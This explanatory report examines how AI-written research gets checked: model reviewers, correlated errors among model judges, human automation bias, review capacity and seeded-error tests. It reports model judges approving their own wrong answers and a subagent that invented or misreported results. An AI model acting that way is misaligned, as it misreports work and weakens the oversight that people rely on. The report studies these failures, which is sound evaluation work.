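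On 29 September, the group published recommendations for AI companies. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group urged companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. According to Mediafax, the group also asked for formal proofs as far as possible. OpenAI said it drew on this advice for the October release. But Engadget reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, giving only an average equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

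Engadget also wrote that the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs. This appears to be a mistake, because Mediafax reports that the group said its participation did not validate the results. The group called the release a first step toward mathematicians understanding the work. Its name on a release is therefore evidence that OpenAI consulted experts about publication, but not that they approved the proofs.

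Supporters of the release point to the scale of the achievement. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics and considers it more important than the Navier–Stokes result, according to Infobae. Another argument for the release is that publishing the manuscripts early let anyone look for errors or start using the ideas. In September, OpenAI had claimed more than 100 solutions to open problems without publishing the proofs, and mathematicians complained that they could not verify them.

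The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, Fakti reports. Others objected to the extra work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even reading the roughly 40-page list of abstracts was overwhelming. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on the results, but mathematicians who did not ask for this work will still have to do much of the checking.

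Townsend's proposal addresses part of this complaint. He thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have required the rest to be verified before they were announced. OpenAI instead published everything with a warning and left readers to separate the verified results from the others. Townsend's approach would have produced a smaller first release of more reliable theorems, but it would have delayed correct results that are hard to formalize. It would not have made the papers clearer or ensured that they matched their Lean files.

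OpenAI has since used both approaches. On 26 October, it announced solutions to three more problems and released the model's output for two of them. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in any number of dimensions. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem.

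The third claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory has a sound mathematical basis and a property called a mass gap. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced the proof is correct. This spares mathematicians from checking a proof that might soon be found wrong, but it leaves the first review of a mathematical claim to physicists, and nobody outside the committee can yet test the claim.

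## How reliable is one language model as the reviewer of another's work?

Lean can confirm that a theorem holds, but not that the result is new, important or clearly explained. Many pipelines use another language model to review these qualities. In the most detailed test so far, experts rated 82 to 86% of model reviewers' criticisms as correct, and many as important. But models tend to miss the same errors, so adding more model reviewers helps less than it would if they missed errors independently.

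### How an automated reviewer works

Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer to grade the papers that The AI Scientist writes. The version in their *Nature* article of March 2026 uses OpenAI's o4-mini and works in three steps:

1. Software extracts the text from the manuscript's PDF.
2. The model reads the text along with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It scores the paper, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It does this five times.
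3. The same model reads the five reviews and makes one decision, as an area chair does at a conference.

The five reviews that Lu and colleagues call independent all come from o4-mini with identical prompts and differ only through random variation. If the model consistently overlooks a type of error, five reviews will not reveal it. The reviewer also has to judge novelty from memory because it does not search the literature, and it cannot tell whether a result is real because it does not see the experiment logs.

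### Agreement with past decisions

Lu and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. Their main measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects)

Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because conferences reject most papers. On 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, a program that rejected everything would have been right 65% of the time, as often as the Automated Reviewer, but its balanced accuracy would have been 50%, compared with the reviewer's 69%. On papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%.

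Human committees do not agree with each other much more often. In 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first accepted (48%) and rejected 462 of the 558 that the first rejected (83%). These shares average about 65%, which Lu and colleagues report as 66%. The comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

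The Automated Reviewer and the human committee made different mistakes. The reviewer accepted 45% of the papers from 2017 to 2024 that ICLR had rejected, while the second NeurIPS committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. If ICLR accepted 35 out of 100 papers, the reviewer would accept about 29 of those 35 and about 29 of the 65 that ICLR rejected, so about half of the papers it accepted would be ones that ICLR had rejected.

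When a pipeline uses such a reviewer as a gate, wrong acceptances matter more than balanced accuracy. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues told the model to reject papers when uncertain. Wrong acceptances fell from 45% to 18% and wrong rejections rose from 15% to 41%, while balanced accuracy barely changed. They saw no meaningful improvement and kept the original prompt, but the stricter one would probably make a better gate.

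When a language model's verdicts agree with past conference decisions, this suggests that the model recognises some of what conference reviewers reward. It does not show that the model finds errors, because it can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. The decisions are also an unreliable standard. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, point out that when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2014 and 2021, one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Some conference reviews are now written by AI, which makes agreement with recent decisions even harder to interpret.

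The reviewer's reliability matters most when its opinion guides later work. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to AI reviews, and warns that a better writer will not make the process reliable if the reviewer rewards the wrong changes. Lu and colleagues' finding that newer models write better papers has a similar weakness because it relies on the Automated Reviewer's scores.

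### Three papers sent to a workshop

Lu and colleagues also tested their system on human reviewers by submitting three AI-written papers, with the organisers' consent, to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had decided to do before submission.

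The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the paper. But Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* notes that they did no final review after the withdrawal, so they could still have rejected it.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance of acceptance, there would be a 97% chance of at least one getting in, so one acceptance out of three is modest evidence of quality. The team had also selected the three papers from 37 drafts after checking their topics, code and formatting, although nobody edited the text. Scientific American reported that the accepted paper was mediocre, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

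The Automated Reviewer also rated all three below that standard. When the team adapted the reviewer's prompt for a workshop, it rated one paper above the bar, the same one the human reviewers had favoured. A random pick from the three would have matched theirs a third of the time, so this result provides little evidence about the Automated Reviewer's reliability.

### Judging each criticism separately

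Kim, Yoon and colleagues avoided the problem of noisy verdicts by testing individual criticisms. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 manuscripts, all later published in *Nature* or its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three models, which could search the web and open any supplementary files and code.

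For each criticism, an expert first decided whether it was correct and clearly stated. If so, the expert rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, the expert then judged whether it came with enough evidence. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well evidenced.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Met all three |
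|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated person on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated person on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. GPT-5.2 scored clearly higher than that reviewer on the combined measure, and the other two models were statistically tied with the reviewer.

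The models' lead on significance may be partly due to a limit on how many criticisms they could make. Each model could make at most five, while people had no limit and averaged nearly nine. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the models, but it could equally have helped them, since a reviewer limited to five points will presumably leave out typing errors. Significance was also the hardest quality to judge. Two experts rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness.

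### Errors specific to AI reviewers

The experts' written comments describe 16 weaknesses of the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting some of the material needed to reproduce its analysis. An expert replied that the collaboration keeps this material inside CERN, its host laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to publish it. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

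In 37 comments, experts reported that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the manuscript described the correction over several lines, with an equation. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the way an agent summarises earlier files when they no longer fit in its context window. A pipeline can catch many of these mistakes by searching the manuscript for whatever the reviewer says is missing.

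The experts also praised the models for work that people often skip, such as checking statistical methods and reading code. When reviewing a quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the code, and found that readers could not tell which version the authors had run. The expert who rated this criticism admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

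Newer models do not clearly find more problems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues turned the study into an automatic benchmark, in which a model judge replaces the experts, and tested twelve models with the same limit of five criticisms. None raised more than 39% of the human criticisms that experts had rated correct, significant and well evidenced. GPT-5.4 had the highest precision, at 94%, but raised 27% of those human criticisms. With a limit of 15, it raised 42% without losing precision, so the limit of five understates how much a model can find. The benchmark predates the current flagship models.

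### Biases of model judges

A language model acting as a judge tends to favour answers that resemble its own. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had each model grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions against its own. When a judge and another model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

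In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in six small open models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After allowing for differences in leniency, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Hiding the author's name is therefore not enough to prevent this bias.

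Model judges can also favour longer answers, or whichever of two answers they see first. A pipeline can test for order bias by repeating the comparison with the answers swapped and treating the result as undecided if the verdict changes. Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better. Scoring each claim separately helps because extra text then doesn't raise the score by itself.

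Polished writing can also mislead a model reviewer. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that model reviewers often accepted fabricated papers and were barely better than chance at detecting them. The models in that study are now old, but a newer model that reads only the manuscript still can't check the results against logs or code. A pipeline should therefore check the results before a model reviews the paper.

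### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and the pipeline acts if either one raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, an error escapes both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% escape and the second checker adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between:

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

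Here m is the share that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for identical ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured such correlations among model judges that chose the better of two answers. The correlation averaged 0.24 between different models and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained the same way from different random seeds. The table applies these values to the example, although errors in checking reports may be more or less correlated.

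| Two checkers | Correlation | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 40 |
| Different models | 0.24 | 78 |
| Same training, different seeds | 0.36–0.39 | 98–102 |
| Identical blind spots | 1 | 200 |

In this example, adding a second, different model would still be well worthwhile because it cuts the missed errors from 200 to 78, though only 40 would remain if the two models erred independently. A second checker also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, two independent checkers together flag 19%. A majority vote reduces false alarms but can also miss real errors, as it did in Google's audit when only two of five judges noticed a program that scrambled a table.

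Larger panels run into the same limit. For equally correlated votes, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent votes. Adding more judges can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is five in this case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar value, 3.5, for its main panel of ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only two to two and a half independent votes, and that the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Its judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, a task similar to checking whether a source supports a claim.

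Kim, Yoon and colleagues found the same kind of overlap. When they paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. For two human reviewers, the figure was about 3%. The difference is partly because the human reviewers listed more criticisms, which produces many more pairs that cannot match. Even so, two AI reviews with about four criticisms each would typically contain three or four matching pairs, so much of the second review repeats the first.

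Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. No human reviewer had made 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and experts rated about four in five of those as correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in new points, but a panel of only AI reviewers would miss many of the points humans raise.

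### Does a different model help?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own work, that of a related model, and that of a model from another family. A reviewer from another family can be only slightly more independent than a related one. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Having the same developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it raised the rate by about seven.

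More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A pipeline that picks the two best models may therefore get two checkers that miss many of the same errors. Choosing a weaker model makes the pair more different, but the weaker model may miss the stronger one's errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the work of the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself.

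*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares second-model review with a method called CCR. The strongest second model found 58% of factual errors, CCR found 48%, and the weakest second model found 35%. On code, a second model from the GPT family found slightly more errors than CCR (40% against 37%) but raised more false alarms (its precision was 36%, against 47% for CCR). A reviewer's capability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model, and pipeline designers should test each candidate on the kind of work it will check.

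### Hiding the author's reasoning

A checker that reads the author's reasoning may follow it to the same mistake. Jin and colleagues removed that risk by starting each check afresh, with only the image, the question and the proposed answer. The models still accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. When the researchers also hid the answer and had the models solve the problem again, they repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time.

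These models were small, and all the questions were about medical images, where errors were more common than on general images. The rates may be much lower for a frontier model checking text. The result still explains why a fresh start may not be enough, because the same model looking at the same evidence is likely to misread it in the same way.

Such mistakes can become permanent if the checker's verdict guides revision. Jin and colleagues let their models revise answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but had the checker's approval, and at most 6% ended up correct.

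### Giving the checker tools and narrower questions

Jin and colleagues had more success when they changed the question to one about a single visible detail that would settle a disagreement between two answers, such as which side of the body a finding was on. The model examined that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned its observation into a verdict. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. Because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones among those rechecked, the method fixed 2,809 verdicts and spoiled 1,064.

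*VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can usefully check its own work because, as a checker, it can concentrate on one doubtful claim and look up the source or repeat the calculation. As the writer, it has the same tools but must attend to the whole task and may never use them on that claim. Running several attempts also helps, because differences between them show the checker where to look.

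A model reviewer is most useful when it has something specific to test. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models had more trouble detecting missing steps in an argument than contradictions or invented facts, since a missing step leaves no text to question. Adding a human reviewer may therefore do little to catch omissions. *VeriHarness* gives its checker a list of checks, some written by people and some drawn from earlier failures, so that it can look for requirements that every draft left out.

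## How well do people review AI-written research, and can they keep up?

People miss many errors in AI-written research, even in their own fields. In one recent test, experts working alone judged only 60.8% of claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they compared their verdicts with evidence from AI checkers. Experts are good at noticing when a study doesn't answer its question, but this can take days per paper, and few organisations have that much time. At one company where output per developer doubled, the share of code changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%.

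### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. A reviewer may miss an error because the software did not flag it, or abandon a correct judgement because the software's output contradicts it.

People may review AI-written research better if they are answerable for their decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias.

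Using AI to do the work may also make people worse at checking it. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it did not save them significant time on average. The experiments tested learning rather than review, but reviewers need the same skills.

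### Experts working alone

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists check reports by deep research agents. The specialists were PhD students who had each published as first author in the relevant field. Each student wrote six research questions, received reports answering them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students knew that the task contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

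For each report, the students checked about 40 sentences that the researchers had chosen because they were important or likely to be wrong. The hidden tests were 143 claims with known answers. The researchers had planted an error in 120 of them, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The other 23 were correct.

The students reported high confidence but judged 60.8% of these claims correctly, making 56 mistakes. At least 33 of the mistakes involved planted errors, since only 23 of the claims were correct, and the real number is probably higher. Of the claims without planted errors, 27% turned out to be unsupported, though the selection favoured risky sentences.

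A pilot study suggests some reasons. One difficult claim could take hours to settle, and the checkers' attention faded over long sessions. Someone who specialised in one branch of language-model research was slower and less accurate on a report about even a neighbouring branch. Senior researchers often noticed fewer fine details than PhD students did. Huang and colleagues did not measure these effects separately and had no comparison group without the warning about hidden tests. Expertise and the warning were clearly not enough, but either may have helped.

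The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a report with 300 claims would take 125 hours. Ordinary claims should be quicker to check than ones selected for risk, but few organisations could spend even a quarter of that time on each report.

### Judging a disagreement

The same students then went through three rounds in which an AI checker challenged their verdicts. For each disputed claim, they saw the checker's verdict and reasons, and changed their own verdict only if the checker had stronger evidence. They knew that both they and the checkers made mistakes, but not how good each checker was.

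| Round | AI checker | Claims that needed expert work | Share of total expert time | Test claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The first audit also directly measures automation bias. On 23 of the test claims, the student was right at first and the checker was wrong. The students gave up the correct answer on four of these, or 17%. On another 40 claims, the checker was right and the student was wrong at first, and the students corrected 32 of their answers. Students using the checker also did better than the checker alone, which was right on about 73% of the claims.

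The checker was also wrong on the remaining 16 claims that the students had got wrong, and the students corrected none of them. Any process that sends only disagreements to a person will miss the mistakes that the person and the software share. The stronger checkers in later rounds probably exposed some of these mistakes. A pipeline could also send reviewers a few claims on which the person and the software agree.

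Huang and colleagues had no control group of students who rechecked their work without an AI checker, so some of the improvement may come from looking again. Still, the size of the gain suggests that pipelines would use reviewers better by giving them specific disputes to settle, with the evidence for each side, instead of a whole report to read and approve.

A team without time to settle every dispute would still benefit. In a simulation, settling a random quarter of the disputes in each round brought accuracy to 76.2% by the third audit. Settling half brought it to 85.3%, and three quarters to 89.5%.

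### What the original authors noticed

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer research questions that have no fixed measure of success. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data that a model for tabular data was built to handle.

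An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the web. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

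These papers would probably have passed most of the checks described in earlier sections. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final drafts, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. In five cases a subagent had invented or misreported a result, but the lead agent caught the error each time.

Reviewers objected to the reasoning in the papers. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". He also noted that it added little to two earlier studies. In the paper on personas, the agent appeared to have picked the main traits by hand, and one of its measures may have been circular. Checking the numbers against the logs would not reveal any of these problems.

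AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But that reviewer listed the fatal faults alongside many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. In these two cases, the human experts mainly added a judgement about which faults mattered most.

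Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, and they disclose this. Repeating the question on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol led to much the same problems, but stronger models have since appeared.

This kind of review also required days of work from people with months of experience with the exact question. Ordinary peer reviewers, such as those in the workshop test of The AI Scientist, have much less time, and NeurIPS doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line.

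### When should a person step in?

The agents had settled on weak experiments long before the authors read the drafts. Liu and colleagues tested whether human input works better at some stages than others. AutoResearchClaw wrote papers on ten topics under seven arrangements, and the guidance for any given stage was the same across arrangements. As in their test of the numerical gate, acceptance required a quality score of 5 out of 10.

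| When a person stepped in | Valid papers | Average quality | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Before the experiments only | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiments only | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| At key decisions before and after the experiments | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At every change of phase | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| At every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

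Liu and colleagues report that 87.5% of papers were accepted with input at key decisions and 50% with input at every stage. These rates leave out topics without a valid paper. Across all ten topics, seven papers were accepted with input at key decisions and five with input at every stage, a difference that could easily be chance. The average scores differ more clearly.

The two arrangements also differed in what the person contributed, with substantive advice at key decisions in one and simple approval at many of the extra steps in the other. The result therefore suggests that approving every step adds little, but it doesn't show that frequent, careful review is harmful. Late input alone could not make up for a lack of usable experiments, which is consistent with what happened to the agents in the NeurIPS test.

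### When output doubles

The best evidence on reviewers' capacity comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version.

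| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. On these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many without commenting as before.

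Code quality did not obviously drop at the company. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and fixes after AI-written changes were no more common than expected. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and any long-term difficulty in maintaining the code. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using it, so the effects may be smaller at other firms.

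*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI for open-source software were closed without an explicit review. Such pull requests passed faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers who did not own the code than when they came from core members. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell.

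Errors may be harder to catch in research reports than in code, because faulty code can fail a test or crash, while a false sentence can stay in a report until someone looks up its source. Reading faster doesn't always speed up review either, as mathematicians found with OpenAI's long and barely readable proofs.

### Peer reviews written by AI

Some peer reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had fully generated 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference, or about 15,900.

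The detector relies on the style of the text, and nobody has confirmed who wrote each review. Some of the flagged reviews must be false alarms, but probably too few to change the overall finding. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, about 600 of the 15,900 flagged reviews would be mistakes. At 5%, more than 3,000 would be mistakes, and AI would still have written about one in six of all reviews.

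A more serious limit is that the detector can't distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely and asked a model to turn notes into prose from one who pasted the paper into a model and submitted the output. The estimate therefore doesn't show that 21% of reviews lacked human judgement. But an editor who receives three reviews can no longer assume that three people have read the paper. If several of the reviews come from similar models, they may all miss the same errors.

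### How AI companies supervise their own models

AI companies have the same problem with their own research, and most of the evidence about how they handle it is self-reported. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

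According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The figure covers six months and leaves out failed tasks. It doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person may intervene because they understand the code and see a flaw, or only because a run has failed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's next goal, a system that sets its own research questions, would involve less human supervision.

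Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues note that the person could do their part without understanding the work. The 26% figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how automated each task was.

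Some employees of AI companies describe losing touch with the details of their work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are individual accounts that Bodkin and colleagues chose to support an argument, so they don't show how common the problem is. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

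Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people still understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until someone could.

Auditors could not examine everything, so they would take a sample. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is:

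chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits would find nothing about 40% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent. Audits on this scale could reveal that a company's staff had widely lost track of their models' work, but they would miss most individual errors because most of the work would never be audited.

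## How can anyone measure whether a verification stage works?

When a checker reports no errors, the document may be sound, or the checker may have missed every error in it. To tell which, a pipeline's owner needs to know the checker's recall, the share of real errors it finds. The owner can estimate recall by planting known errors, or by having people examine a random sample of the claims the checker passed.

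In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) give an example from their company, Lumivate, where an automatic gate tests the conversations of an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects.

The model judge behind the gate had flagged many such problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. The gate never used these notes, because it failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. A test of the judge alone would have missed this fault, so a useful test has to cover the whole stage, up to the point where it blocks or changes something. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a similar loss in the automated peer reviewer it presents, whose final review left out some errors recorded in its working log.

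### Planting known errors

In a seeded-error test, someone plants known mistakes in a copy of a document and counts how many the checker finds:

recall = planted errors found / planted errors

real errors in total ≈ real errors found / recall

Suppose the checker finds 40 of 50 planted errors. Its recall is 80%, but with only 50 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 90%. If the checker also found 120 real errors, there were probably about 120 / 0.8 = 150, so about 30 remain. Across the interval, the number remaining ranges from about 13 to 60. The 120 must be confirmed errors, because counting false alarms would inflate the total.

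A checker with a good overall figure can also be weak on one type of error. If the 50 planted errors are split evenly among five types, each type has only ten. If the checker finds eight of ten invented quotations, its true recall for them could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. An owner who needs to know whether the checker catches one kind of error should plant many more of that kind.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

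The estimate of 30 remaining errors assumes that the checker finds real errors as often as planted ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows that the measured detection rate depends heavily on which errors are planted. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The first set of errors was so basic that the models found almost all of them. He then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. On the final set, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30.

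Together, the systems found 93 errors and missed seven, all of which were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the study reported all its measures, manipulations and exclusions, and no system flagged that the researchers might have left some out.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, controlled the difficulty of the errors more carefully. They used a model to insert subtle, intermediate and blatant errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. A subtle numerical error might make a figure in the abstract differ from the one in the body at the second decimal place, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The three strongest systems found 57 to 73% of the subtle errors.

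| Test | Planted errors | Best system found |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 100 in 10 papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 in 15 papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 in 15 papers | 81% |
| *ProReviewer* | 115, one in each paper | 27% |

The errors in the last test altered a finding, a result or a conclusion, so detecting them often required following the paper's reasoning. The reviewers also differed, and the best one used a small model, so the errors alone do not explain the gap. Still, a recall figure means little without a description of the planted errors.

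A test result also applies only to one combination of model, instructions and tools. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, three frontier models found 60.5%, 36.7% and 11.9% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 28.8% with that request and 61.0% with detailed instructions. It had the same tools both times, but it wrote and ran scripts to check the paper only when given the detailed instructions. A pipeline's owner should therefore repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt.

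A verification stage can raise its recall simply by flagging more. Litvak's best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and the 11 systems he lists made more than 3,600 comments on ten papers. Many of those comments must overlap, and some probably describe real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked how many were right.

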